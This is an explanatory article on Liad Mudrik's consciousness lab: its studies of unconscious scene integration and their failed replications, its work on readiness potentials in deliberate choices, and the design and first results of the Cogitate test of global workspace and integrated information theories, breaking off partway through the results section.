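# Liad Mudrik's lab at Tel Aviv University and the science of consciousness applied to AI

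## The lab and its experiments on unconscious processing and voluntary choice, 2011 to 2026

Liad Mudrik is a cognitive neuroscientist and philosopher who runs a laboratory at Tel Aviv University. She works in the science of consciousness, a field in which psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers try to work out how brains give rise to experience and what experience is for. Mudrik also co-leads the Cogitate Consortium, which tested two leading theories of consciousness together, and has co-written work on whether AI systems could be conscious. Most of her lab's own experiments examine how people's brains process pictures they are not aware of seeing.

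Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or see a face. Processing is unconscious when a stimulus affects a person's brain or behaviour but the person does not experience the stimulus.

Mudrik wrote two doctoral dissertations at Tel Aviv University. According to a biography from the Weizmann Institute, her psychology dissertation dealt with the role of consciousness and attention when people come across things that do not fit their surroundings, and her philosophy dissertation analysed how neuroscientists treat the mind-body problem. Her entry in the CV registry Ciência Vitae dates both to 2012. She then spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher in the neuroscientist Christof Koch's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, and joined the Tel Aviv faculty in 2015. Mudrik Lab's *The Team* lists her as co-director of the Brain,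 Mind and Consciousness programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research institute.

The lab's central question, according to Mudrik Lab's *Research Projects*, is what consciousness does. Roughly, the lab tests whether the brain can carry out a task on a stimulus that the person doesn't consciously experience. If it can, consciousness isn't necessary for that task. If the task reliably fails without experience, consciousness may be what makes it possible. Much of the lab's work has focused on two tasks: combining separate pieces of information into a meaningful whole, and deciding what to do.

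### Measuring what a person did not see

Everything in this research hangs on showing that the participant really was unaware. There are two ways to check, and neither is safe alone.

One way to measure awareness is to ask participants what they experienced. Many laboratories use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear" to "clear". But people apply the scale differently. A cautious participant reports no experience for the same faint impression that a bolder one calls a brief glimpse, so a study full of cautious participants will seem to find a lot of unconscious processing.

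The other is to make people choose, for example, whether the hidden number was larger or smaller than five, with no "don't know" option. Someone who saw nothing should be right about half the time. Researchers usually express the result as d′ (d-prime). For a yes-or-no task, they convert the rates of correct and false "yes" answers to standard-deviation units, then subtract the second from the first. A d′ of zero means the answers carry no information about the stimulus.

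Forced-choice results are also ambiguous, although the method looks stricter. Suppose a participant reports seeing nothing but still picks the right answer 60% of the time. The participant may have had a faint experience that they did not count, or unconscious processing may have guided the guess. In *Studying unconscious processing*, a paper that Mudrik co-led, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) concede that no definitive method can tell these apart. Their working definition of conscious processing is a reportable experience of the relevant content. Some theorists reject this definition because they think people experience more than they can report.

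### The chessboard in the oven

The lab's best-known early result came from continuous flash suppression, a technique that uses a stereoscope to show each eye a different image. One eye gets "Mondrians", patterns of coloured blocks that change about ten times a second. The other gets a still picture, faint at first. The flashing patterns dominate, so the participant sees only them for some seconds. Meanwhile, the experimenter gradually raises the picture's contrast and fades the Mondrians until the picture breaks through. The participant presses a button to show which side it appeared on, and the experimenter measures the time to that press. If one type of picture regularly breaks through sooner, the experimenter infers that the brain distinguished the types while both were still invisible.

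Mudrik, Breska and colleagues (2011), in *Integration Without Awareness*, applied this to scenes with an out-of-place object. Eighteen people took part. Ordinary pictures showed scenes such as a woman putting food in an oven or a player handling a basketball, and the altered versions had a chessboard in place of the food and a watermelon in place of the ball. The altered scenes became visible sooner than the ordinary ones.

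A chessboard and an oven are both ordinary, and only the combination is strange. So if the combination changed how quickly the picture emerged, the brain must have related the object to its background before the person saw either. Many researchers had thought such integration was the main job of consciousness. Mudrik and her co-authors concluded that integration does not need awareness, though dealing with novel situations might. "Unconscious processes are much more sophisticated and deeper than was previously believed," Mudrik said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Discover We’ve Been Underestimating the Unconscious Mind*.

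A second result pointed the same way. Mudrik and Koch (2013), in *Differential processing of invisible congruent and incongruent scenes*, hid pictures by masking, flashing each one very briefly and covering it with another pattern. The pictures showed, for instance, a man pouring coffee into a mug or into a roll of toilet paper. Participants then saw a visible scene and judged whether it made sense. They were slower to judge it when the hidden scene had not made sense.

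### How the claim came apart

The breakthrough measure has a built-in weakness because people press the button after the picture has become visible. The response time therefore includes whatever happens while they start to see it and decide to respond. A difference in those last moments would look just like a difference in unconscious processing. The pictures also differ physically, since a chessboard has sharper edges and stronger contrasts than a tray of food.

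Outside the lab, Moors and colleagues addressed the second worry in *Scene Integration Without Awareness* (2016). They ran three experiments and included upside-down scenes, which keep the edges and contrasts but make the meaning harder to grasp. They found no convincing evidence that odd scenes broke through into awareness faster, whether upright or upside down.

That left the masking result, which the lab itself later called into question. Biderman and Mudrik (2017), in *Evidence for Implicit—But Not Unconscious—Processing of Object-Scene Relations*, could not reproduce the slowdown, and their Bayesian analysis favoured there being no effect. They did find a more limited effect, in which people who consciously saw an odd scene for a brief moment took longer to process it even if they failed to notice what was odd about it. This differs from unconscious processing of a scene, because people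 were conscious of the scene and missed only its oddness.

Brain imaging did not support the original claim either. In *Imaging object-scene relations processing in visible and invisible natural scenes*, Faivre, Dubois and colleagues (2019) found that brain signals differed between ordinary and odd scenes when the scenes were visible, but not when they were invisible. A classifier trained to detect subtler patterns also failed to distinguish the two kinds of scene when they were invisible.

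*No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (2024), listed in Mudrik Lab's *Publications*, reports a similar result for arithmetic. Earlier work had suggested that people can start and follow an arithmetic rule unconsciously, but Tal and Mudrik found no evidence of this when they repeated it.

In the most thorough test, *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (2025) dropped the background scene and tested whether the brain can distinguish a hidden pair of related objects, such as a camera and a tripod, from an unrelated pair, such as fireworks and chewing gum. Two experiments measured priming. Participants were shown one pair, which they either saw or did not see, and then judged whether a second, visible pair was related. Priming would make them answer faster when both pairs were related or both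 unrelated. Three more experiments used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltage on the scalp, to measure the N400, a negative deflection about 400 milliseconds after a stimulus that is larger when items do not belong together.

| Experiment | Participants | First or only pair | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Visible | Priming | 1,419 ms when pairs matched, 1,583 ms when they did not |
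| 2 | 25 | Hidden | Priming | 1,415 ms and 1,414 ms |
| 3 | 24 | Hidden | N400 | No difference found; Bayes factor 0.62 |
| 4 | 45 | Hidden, weaker mask | N400 | No difference; Bayes factor 0.082 |
| 5 | 12 | Visible | N400 | Clear difference; Bayes factor 70.1 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. By the convention used here, values above 3 support an effect, values below a third support its absence, and values in between are inconclusive. By that standard, the third experiment is weak evidence by itself, and the fourth is the one to rely on. The fifth experiment displayed the objects for the same 30 milliseconds as the fourth but delayed the mask. Its results show that this exposure was long enough for the brain to relate the objects, provided the person saw them.

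The study has two weaknesses. In the fourth experiment, participants who reported seeing nothing still had a d′ of 0.12 when guessing whether the pair was related, which is tiny but reliably above zero, so some information got through, consciously or not. More seriously, none of the hidden conditions shows that the brain processed the objects at all. Palgi and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have failed to relate two objects, to handle two at once, or to recognise even one through the mask. The result is strong evidence against the broad claim of 2011, but weaker evidence that the function of consciousness is integration in particular.

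Some unconscious effects do hold up, but they are mostly narrow. Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014), in *Information integration without awareness*, had already argued that unconscious integration is limited to small stretches of space and time, to simple associations, or to ones that people first learned consciously. Later evidence fits that view better than the main claim from 2011. Palgi and colleagues cite a study in which people integrated hidden letters only when the letters were close together, and another in which hidden sights and sounds interacted only after participants had encountered them consciously. Papers from the lab in 2020 and 2025 also report positive results. One found that unconscious context affects whether people read an ambiguous shape as a letter or a number, but it found no effects at the level of words. The other found that training can strengthen response priming,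 in which a hidden stimulus speeds up or slows down a simple key press.

### How selection produces false positives

Regression to the mean, a statistical effect, is one likely reason so many early findings looked solid. Researchers often test everyone's awareness, discard the participants who did better than chance, and analyse the rest as "unaware". But a short test is noisy, so some people who saw a little will score low through bad luck.

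In an invented example, 200 participants are shown a hidden picture and take a 40-trial awareness test. Half see nothing, so their true accuracy is 50% and the picture has no effect on them. The other half see a little. Their true accuracy is 60%, and the picture speeds their responses by 20 milliseconds. The researcher keeps only those with 22 or fewer correct answers, which on average leaves about 79 of the unaware participants and 31 of the partly aware ones. These 110 people average about 48% on the test, so they appear to have seen nothing. They also show an average priming effect of nearly 6 milliseconds, but all of it comes from the 31 who saw a little. If the same 110 people took a second test, their average would rise to about 53%.

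The same thing happens when researchers keep only the trials that a participant rated as unseen. Longer awareness tests reduce the problem, but researchers have tended to run too few trials. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies in which the awareness test averaged 82 trials, while the measure of the supposed unconscious effect averaged 335.

This bias creates false effects but does not readily hide real ones, so it cannot explain the null results in the hidden conditions of Palgi and colleagues. A null average could still hide real unconscious effects if they ran in opposite directions in different people and cancelled out. Yaron, Faivre, Mudrik and Mazor examined this possibility in 2025 and rejected it in a paper titled *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*.

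### A database and a set of rules

The lab has responded by studying the methods themselves. Schreiber, Stockart and Mudrik (2025), in *The UnconTrust Database for Studies of Unconscious Semantic Processing and Attentional Allocation*, catalogued 426 experiments on whether people extract meaning from stimuli they do not perceive, or shift attention towards them. Two people independently coded how each experiment hid the stimulus and measured awareness, and which participants or trials it excluded. Only 97 of the experiments checked awareness on every trial. In 289, the check came after the main experiment, when participants may be tired, bored or better practised. Forty-five used a verbal debriefing. The database covers behavioural studies of healthy adults, found in searches that ended in 2020. So far it has mainly served to describe what researchers did, but others can use it to investigate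 whether their methods drove their results.

The paper by Stockart and colleagues is an attempt to agree on better habits. Thirty-two researchers, believers and sceptics among them, held three meetings and voted, and a recommendation needed two thirds of the votes. Ten passed. The most consequential ones tell researchers to:

- use both reports and forced choice, and collect them on every trial where possible;
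- aim the forced-choice question at the very feature that is supposed to have the unconscious effect;
- include trials with no stimulus, to catch people who report seeing things that are not there;
- run enough awareness trials to detect weak awareness;
- show that misclassified participants or trials do not explain the result.

The rest concern which scale to use, how to treat its ratings, and how to define terms and justify choices in print.

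The agreement is weaker than the list suggests. Only 78% preferred the Perceptual Awareness Scale, and several authors feel strongly that it should not be the standard, since it does not solve the problem that some people report cautiously and others boldly. Most would count trials rated a "brief glimpse" as conscious, but a minority argues that a person can glimpse something without any experience of the feature that matters. The group endorsed no correction for regression to the mean because the available ones are too new. It left nine further issues open, including whether to ask about the whole stimulus or one feature, and whether a stimulus should be always invisible or only sometimes.

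Mask strength is also hard to set, because a mask that is too weak lets participants become aware of the stimulus, and one that is too strong may eliminate the processing that the experiment is looking for. In 2026 Elbaz, Yaron and Mudrik published a calibration procedure for estimating the threshold below which a stimulus stays invisible.

### Choices that matter and choices that do not

The lab's other main research topic is whether consciousness has any part in voluntary action. The debate goes back to the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it and to note on a clock when they decided to. EEG recordings showed that a slow build-up of negative voltage before each movement, called the readiness potential, began before the reported moment of decision. Libet and others took this as a sign that the brain decides unconsciously and that the feeling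 of deciding comes too late to cause anything.

But nothing depended on those movements. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), by the neuroscientist Uri Maoz, the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe, Koch and Mudrik, compared them with choices people had reasons for. The researchers tested 20 people and analysed data from 18. Each participant first rated 50 non-profit organisations, whose causes included gun control and abortion, and then completed 360 trials, each showing two of the causes. In deliberate blocks, participants pressed a left or right key to choose which organisation might receive $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, both would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. The money was real, although a lottery decided which choices paid out. The screens and finger movements were the same in both conditions.

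As intended, participants took longer over deliberate choices (2.3 seconds on average) than arbitrary ones (1 second), and their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings more often (91% of the time, compared with 52%). The researchers found a readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but none, or at most a much weaker one, before deliberate choices. A later signal tied to moving the left or right hand was the same for both kinds of choice, so participants were preparing their movements in both cases.

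Maoz and colleagues explain this with a model that Aaron Schurger and colleagues had proposed. Activity $x$ drifts upwards, leaks away and jitters at random:

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + \text{noise}$$

Here $I$ is a steady push, $k$ is the leak, and movement follows when $x$ crosses a threshold. When nothing favours one moment over another, noise largely determines when the crossing happens. Averaging many such runs, aligned at the crossing, produces a smooth ramp because every run in the average ended high. No decision had been made when the ramp began, even though the ramp looks like a decision under way. (This is selection on noise again, as with the "unaware" participants.) In deliberate choices, the values of the options drive a separate process to its threshold, so the noisy process stops at a random level and the average stays almost flat.

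Deliberate choices took more than twice as long as arbitrary ones, which might have blurred or displaced the signal. To check this, the researchers compared each person's fastest deliberate trials with their slowest arbitrary ones. This cut the gap to about 230 milliseconds, and the contrast remained. The evidence that the signal was completely absent from deliberate choices is weaker, and with 18 participants it is safer to say that it was strongly reduced. In the original analysis, the Bayes factors for deliberate choices were 0.47 and 0.97, both inconclusive. Changing the baseline brought the figure to 0.332, just under the conventional threshold of one third. An analysis of the signal's slope gave firmer support for absence, with Bayes factors of 0.09 for hard choices and 0.31 for easy ones.

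Even the weaker reading counts against Libet's argument. People hold each other responsible for choices made for reasons, and a signal that fades during such choices cannot show that they are unconscious. The fading does not show that they are conscious either. Maoz and colleagues did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, partly because watching a clock alters the readiness potential. They also expect that other brain activity precedes deliberate choices.

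In *Free will without consciousness?* (2022), Mudrik and a group that included the philosopher Adina Roskies focused on unconscious influences on people's choices rather than on the readiness potential. They argue that such influences do not threaten free will in general, but can make a person less free in a particular situation. How much less free depends partly on how strong the influences are, and the evidence for that comes from the same disputed experiments with hidden stimuli.

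## How the test of two theories of consciousness was designed, up to 2023

The lab uses hidden pictures to study what the brain can do without consciousness. A theory of consciousness has to explain why some brain activity comes with experience at all. From 2018, Mudrik helped lead a direct test of two such theories, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT). Their supporters disagree about what consciousness is and where in the brain to look for it.

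### What the two theories claim

GNWT grew out of work by the psychologist Bernard Baars, and its main proponent is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. In this theory, the brain has many specialised modules, such as those for recognising faces or words, which work in parallel and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it across the brain, so that the person can report it, remember it or act on it.

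Proponents of both theories co-wrote the plan for the test, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. They describe the workspace as a network of neurons with long-range connections across several brain regions. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is among the most important of these regions. About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, activity that passes a threshold triggers a sudden amplification across the network, called ignition.

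Ignition marks an update to the workspace's content, so the workspace need not keep firing while someone looks at an unchanging picture. Temporary changes in the connections between neurons can store the content without continued firing until something new happens, such as the picture vanishing, and the network ignites again. A continuous experience could therefore rest on two short bursts of activity, one when the picture appears and one when it vanishes.

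The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi instead built IIT by starting from experience. He holds that every experience exists for its subject, has structure, is specific, forms a unity and has definite borders. He then works out what a physical system would need to have the same properties. He concludes that its parts must affect one another so that the whole has an effect on itself beyond the effects of the separate parts. A quantity called phi measures this additional effect.

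Two switches can illustrate phi. Each updates once a second by copying the other's last position. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. If the links are cut and each switch receives random input instead, that state comes up only one time in four, so the cut loses $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits. If each switch had copied only itself, cutting between them would lose nothing, and the pair would not count as a whole. Phi is roughly the loss from the least damaging cut, although the full theory uses a more elaborate measure and considers causes as well as effects.

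According to IIT, the neurons that matter for consciousness are the set with the highest phi, and the experience is identical to the cause-effect structure they form. The structure therefore has to last as long as the experience does, but nothing has to be broadcast. Tononi and his colleagues expect to find this set mainly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, where they think the grid-like wiring best supports high phi.

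Broadcasting is GNWT's computational core, and integrated information is IIT's mathematical core. The prefrontal cortex and the hot zone are proposals about how the brain implements them. The experiment tested only these biological proposals. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which reports the results, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) concede that the cores are hard to test directly. IIT's core is hard to test because calculating phi in full requires knowing how a system behaves from every possible state, and 300 on-off units have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

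This limits how much a failed prediction about the brain can count against a theory, because a theorist can revise the biology and keep the core. A successful prediction is also ambiguous, because other theories share some of the predictions. For example, supporters of recurrent processing theory hold that feedback loops within sensory areas are enough for consciousness, so they also expect to find the contents of consciousness at the back of the brain.

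### What the earlier evidence was worth

Many experiments already supported each theory. Mudrik's student Itay Yaron worked with Mudrik, the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and the psychologist Michael Pitts to examine how that support had built up. Their 2022 paper, *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories*, covered GNWT, IIT, recurrent processing theory and higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state.

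They searched for papers that named one of the theories or cited one of twelve key works, which gave 6,938 records. They kept the papers that used a neuroscientific technique and interpreted the results in light of at least one of the theories. This left 365 papers from 2001 to 2019, reporting 412 experiments. Yaron coded each experiment's methods, findings and conclusions, and Mudrik settled doubtful cases. They recorded the interpretations as published, even where they thought them wrong.

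Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory. Researchers designed 35% to test a theory's predictions, while in 41% they used a theory afterwards to interpret their results. Just 7% tested predictions from more than one theory. Experiments designed as tests were more likely to challenge a theory than those interpreted through a theory afterwards.

Yaron and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict, from an experiment's methods alone, whether it would support GNWT, IIT or recurrent processing theory. They left out higher-order theories because there were too few experiments on them. The classifier was right about 80% of the time. Guessing from how often experiments supported each theory overall would have been right about 68% of the time, so knowing the methods improved accuracy by only some 13 percentage points.

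The most informative feature was whether an experiment concerned states or contents of consciousness. Research on states compares, say, waking with anaesthesia, and research on contents compares seeing a picture with missing it. 79% of the experiments supporting IIT concerned states, and 73% of those supporting GNWT concerned contents. In the commentary *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, the psychologist Axel Cleeremans argued that the classifier's success is "not necessarily indicative of pervasive bias", because the theories often address different aspects of consciousness.

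Further analyses favour Cleeremans's reading. In research on states, neither the type of experiment nor the recording technique predicted which theory a study supported. In research on contents, the technique predicted this slightly better than the baseline (63% against 57%), but the type of experiment did not reliably improve on it. So the 80% figure is better evidence that rival camps study different things than that they pick methods to get the answer they want.

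The findings on timing are more suspicious, because researchers who looked for an early or late signal tended to find it. GNWT's supporters expect the signature of consciousness to come late, and supporters of recurrent processing expect it early. Across the experiments that measured timing, it came at 290 milliseconds on average in those supporting GNWT and 246 in those supporting recurrent processing. Among experiments designed to test a theory, the averages were further apart, at 340 and 228 milliseconds.

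Mudrik told Medical Xpress (2022) that there seemed to be a "built-in confirmation bias" in scientific practice, and that the pooled findings, which implicate almost the entire brain, fit none of the theories. However, sorting experiments by the theory they support tends to produce brain maps that match each theory, because a prefrontal finding is a reason to count an experiment in favour of GNWT. The pooled map probably also includes too many brain areas, since many experiments also pick up activity that leads to an experience or follows from it, such as preparing a report.

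The 15% figure has several possible explanations. Journals are reluctant to publish null results, as Cleeremans points out, and experiments would tend to support a theory that is correct. But researchers generally regard the four theories as incompatible, so correctness can't explain the support for all of them.

### The case for making rivals work together

Melloni, Mudrik, Pitts and Koch argued in *Making the hard problem of consciousness easier* (*Science*, 2021) that separate experiments would let each theory keep gathering support without affecting the others. They proposed that supporters of rival theories instead find the points where the theories differ most, agree on what each predicts, and design an experiment around those differences before anyone sees data. They compared this with Arthur Eddington's use of an eclipse to test Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's. They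 also argued that a question this large needs big, shared projects like those in physics. In their view, only an agreed theory could determine whether brain-injured patients, animals, fetuses or even advanced machines are conscious.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had championed such adversarial collaborations for two decades and, according to Nautilus, advised this one. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he described what could go wrong, using the example of a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her view. When that result came in, within minutes she would find a convincing reason why it didn't. When she designed the experiment, he did the same. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit".

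Kahneman's explanation is that people normally reason forwards, from a theory to its consequences. To foresee how the theory could survive an unwelcome result, they would have to think of an extra assumption they don't yet need. Working backwards to that assumption is much easier once they know the result. The consciousness researchers had promised to take unfavourable results seriously, but Kahneman said, "I predict they will go back on this commitment."

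In their 2021 article, Melloni, Mudrik, Pitts and Koch argued that the results would be useful whatever the theorists did. They allowed that perhaps neither theory was quite correct, and expected other researchers to use the findings to revise the theories or test alternatives. Kahneman likewise thought that a collaboration could succeed without changing its participants' minds. He drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished theories that are improved in response to surprises from theories that are merely defended. Kahneman argued that onlookers can eventually tell which is happening, even if the theorist can't. Ferrante and colleagues also adopted Lakatos's approach, and treated failed predictions as more informative than confirmed ones.

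Preregistration helps here because anyone can compare a later explanation with the original prediction. Readers still have to judge whether the later explanation is good, and they may also favor one of the theories.

### Who ran Cogitate

The project began in March 2018 at a workshop that Koch hosted at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. Mudrik, Melloni, Pitts, Dehaene and Tononi attended, along with the philosopher David Chalmers. Templeton World Charity Foundation decided in May 2019 to fund their proposal, according to its *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*. The foundation committed $20 million to the wider programme, which was to support up to five large projects. According to the foundation, Cogitate's own grant ran from September 2019 to August 2024, with Melloni, at the Max Planck Society in Germany, as its director.

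Mudrik, Pitts and Melloni jointly designed and led the collaboration. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's history of the project, names Dehaene as the proponent of GNWT and Tononi, Koch and Melanie Boly as the proponents of IIT. The proponents helped develop the predictions and approved them in advance. Laboratories with no prior commitment to either theory would then collect the data, using three methods with complementary strengths.

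| Method | What it records | Participants | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen: good on location, slow | 120 | Yale, Nijmegen |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head: fast, less exact on location | 102 | Birmingham, Peking |
| Intracranial EEG (iEEG) | Voltage inside the skull: fast and exact, but only where surgeons have placed electrodes | 34 patients with epilepsy | New York, Harvard, Wisconsin |

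Ferrante and colleagues say that they kept the theories' proponents apart from data acquisition and analysis, but the separation was incomplete. ARC-COGITATE also lists Boly as a principal investigator for the iEEG site in Wisconsin and as an adviser on methods, though not among the people who collected or analysed the recordings. The protocol by Melloni and colleagues had included the two theory leaders in a data analysis team. Mudrik had been a postdoctoral researcher with Koch. None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, but the arrangement relied on openness and shared rules as well as on separating the proponents from the data.

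Under one such rule, the consortium planned to develop its analysis methods on half the data and test them on the other half. Brain recordings allow many defensible analyses, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find something by chance. An analysis that had only picked up noise in the first portion should fail in the second. The consortium later changed the split to one third and two thirds and, according to ARC-COGITATE, amended the preregistration after working on the first third.

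The researchers did not split the iEEG data, because such recordings are rare and the electrodes are in different places in each patient. This is a weakness, since iEEG offers some of the best evidence on timing.

### One trial of the first experiment

Each block of trials begins with an instruction, such as to look out for one particular face and one particular object. The participant fixes their gaze on a mark at the centre of the screen, where pictures appear one at a time. One picture might be a letter turned to the left, which the participant sees clearly but has no reason to respond to. It stays for one second, and a blank screen fills the rest of a two-second period. In the MEG and iEEG versions, a pause of varying length follows, 0.4 seconds on average, so that the participant can't anticipate when the next picture will appear.

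The researchers varied several things from trial to trial:

- **Category:** the picture was a face, an object, a letter or a "false font", an invented character that resembles a letter. Each category had 20 different examples.
- **Orientation:** it faced front, left or right.
- **Duration:** it lasted 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.
- **Relevance:** it was a target, a task-relevant picture or a task-irrelevant one.

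In this block the letter is task-irrelevant. A face other than the one the participant is looking for is task-relevant, because the participant must check it before deciding not to press the button. The chosen face is a target, whichever way it is turned. In other blocks the participant looks for a letter and a false font, so the same letter becomes relevant and all the faces become irrelevant. A full MEG session contained 1,440 trials, an iEEG session 720 and an fMRI session 576.

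The swap addresses the problem with the pooled brain maps. A participant sees the letter whether or not it matters to the task, so brain activity that reflects seeing it should appear in both cases. Activity that appears only when the letter is relevant probably reflects the task. Orientation never mattered to the task. To check that people saw the irrelevant pictures, the researchers gave a surprise memory test in a separate experiment. Participants did about as well on the irrelevant pictures as on the relevant ones.

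Ferrante and colleagues used plainly visible pictures in this experiment, whereas most of the lab's earlier work used hidden ones. They chose visible pictures so that nobody could blame a missing brain signal on a faint stimulus. However, this makes a positive result weaker evidence, because some of the brain's processing of a visible picture may have nothing to do with experiencing it. A second experiment, in which people playing a video game sometimes missed pictures in the background, was meant to compare seen and unseen pictures.

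### The predictions and what would count as failure

The consortium preregistered three predictions for this experiment. Some depend on V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, and on areas that respond most strongly to one category, such as the fusiform face area.

| Question | Expected under IIT | Expected under GNWT | Failure for IIT | Failure for GNWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold the content? | Decoding works best from posterior cortex, and adding prefrontal signals does not improve it | Decoding also works from prefrontal cortex | Category or orientation cannot be decoded from posterior cortex; improvement from prefrontal signals would also count against the theory | Category or orientation cannot be decoded from prefrontal cortex |
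| How does the brain maintain it? | Posterior activity carries the content for as long as the picture lasts | Prefrontal cortex ignites briefly when the picture appears and when it disappears | No sustained, content-specific posterior activity that tracks duration | No brief prefrontal activation at onset and offset |
| Which areas synchronise? | Category-selective areas with V1 and V2, throughout | Category-selective areas with prefrontal cortex, briefly | No sustained synchrony of this kind | No brief synchrony of this kind, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after onset |

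For decoding, the researchers trained a classifier on brain activity from irrelevant trials and tested it on relevant ones, and vice versa. Chance accuracy was 50% for faces versus objects and 33% for the three orientations. A theory passed only if the classifier could decode both category and orientation, but success with one pair of categories and with the orientations of one category was enough. The rule for maintenance was looser, requiring the expected pattern for only one feature, which could be category, identity or orientation.

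A failed decoding prediction would have counted more against GNWT than against IIT. Ferrante and colleagues treated decoding as non-critical for IIT, because that theory concerns the information a system has for itself, and decoding measures what an outside observer can extract. GNWT's proponents had no such reservation, since their theory implies that broadcast content should be available in the prefrontal cortex.

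The prediction about maintenance separates the theories most cleanly. The three durations make it possible to say when each theory's region should be active, in seconds after the picture appears:

| Picture lasts | IIT: posterior cortex | GNWT: prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.5 and 0.8–1.0 |
| 1.0 s | 0.3–0.5 and 0.8–1.0 | 0.3–0.5 and 1.3–1.5 |
| 1.5 s | 0.3–0.5, 0.8–1.0 and 1.3–1.5 | 0.3–0.5 and 1.8–2.0 |

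The later burst is GNWT's risky prediction. Many theories would allow for a prefrontal response when a picture appears, but few give a reason to expect another after it disappears. Melloni and colleagues qualified this prediction in their protocol. In one passage they expect ignition after onset "and possibly also during stimulus offset", and in another they expect it only if the person consciously notices the picture disappear. Participants in this experiment would have found the disappearance hard to miss, because the picture was large, clear and exactly where they were looking.

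## What the Cogitate experiment found and how it was disputed, 2023 to 2026

The consortium announced its first results on 23 June 2023 at New York University, during the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Zimmer (2023) reported in The New York Times that more than 800 people came. Melloni presented the findings on a giant screen, after rock music and a rap about consciousness. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes a chart with red and green highlights for three sets of predictions. IIT had more green than GNWT, and the audience responded as though IIT had won.

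Neither side conceded. Boly said the results confirmed IIT's predictions overall. Dehaene joked that he was following Kahneman's advice by not changing his mind, and said he was happy too. When the moderator asked Melloni for her view, she said she came from a family of divorced parents and added, "And you love them both." Koch also lost a 1998 bet with Chalmers that scientists would find a clear neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years, and gave him wine.

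Press reports credited each theory with some successes and declared no overall winner. The neuroscientist Megan Peters objected to coverage that treated the event as a contest between two theories when many others were still viable, though Quanta's reporter noted that the organisers had staged it like a sporting contest. Counting successful predictions was a poor way to compare the theories, because the consortium had given its predictions different weights, and passing a test that several theories would pass is weaker evidence for a theory than passing one that only it would pass.

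The full results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. Ferrante and colleagues tested 256 people. They used a third of the usable fMRI and MEG data to develop their analyses, so the reported findings come from 73 people in fMRI and 65 in MEG, plus up to 31 with electrodes inside the skull.

### Where the brain held the content

Both theories predicted that a classifier could tell from brain activity what a person was seeing, but they differed on how much the prefrontal cortex would reveal.

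| Method | Face or object, posterior | Face or object, prefrontal | Face orientation, posterior | Face orientation, prefrontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intracranial electrodes | Over 95% | About 70% | About 95% | Not decoded |
| MEG | Above chance | Above chance | About 75% | 35% |
| fMRI | About 75% | About 60% | About 45% | Not decoded |

Chance accuracy was 50% for faces versus objects and 33% for orientation. The percentages are not comparable between methods, partly because the researchers combined trials before decoding orientation from the electrodes and MEG. The comparison between prefrontal and posterior regions is fairer because the electrode analysis used 576 prefrontal and 583 posterior sites, so sparse coverage does not explain the weaker prefrontal result.

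The results for picture category fit both theories. Classifiers trained on task-relevant pictures also worked on irrelevant ones, and vice versa, so the prefrontal signal was not just a by-product of looking for a target.

The orientation results are a problem for GNWT. In the electrode data, Bayes factors of 5 to 9 favoured the hypothesis that prefrontal cortex held no information about face orientation. The MEG figure of 35% is barely above chance, and signals from the back of the brain may have leaked into it. A separate analysis of the electrode data also found no prefrontal information about identity, such as which face or object was on the screen. Participants plainly saw these things, so if the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences, it should have held information about them.

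Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some content, such as abstract categories. GNWT would then need another way to explain how people experience the details. Alternatively, the details may have been present in the prefrontal cortex but too fine for these methods to detect, since the study did not record single neurons.

Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones did not improve decoding and sometimes made it worse. IIT's supporters had predicted this result, but it is hardly evidence against GNWT, because a broadcast can repeat information without adding any.

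### How long the activity lasted

The researchers then asked whether brain activity lasted as long as the picture was shown. They focused on pictures irrelevant to the task and on high-frequency electrical activity, which correlates with neurons firing.

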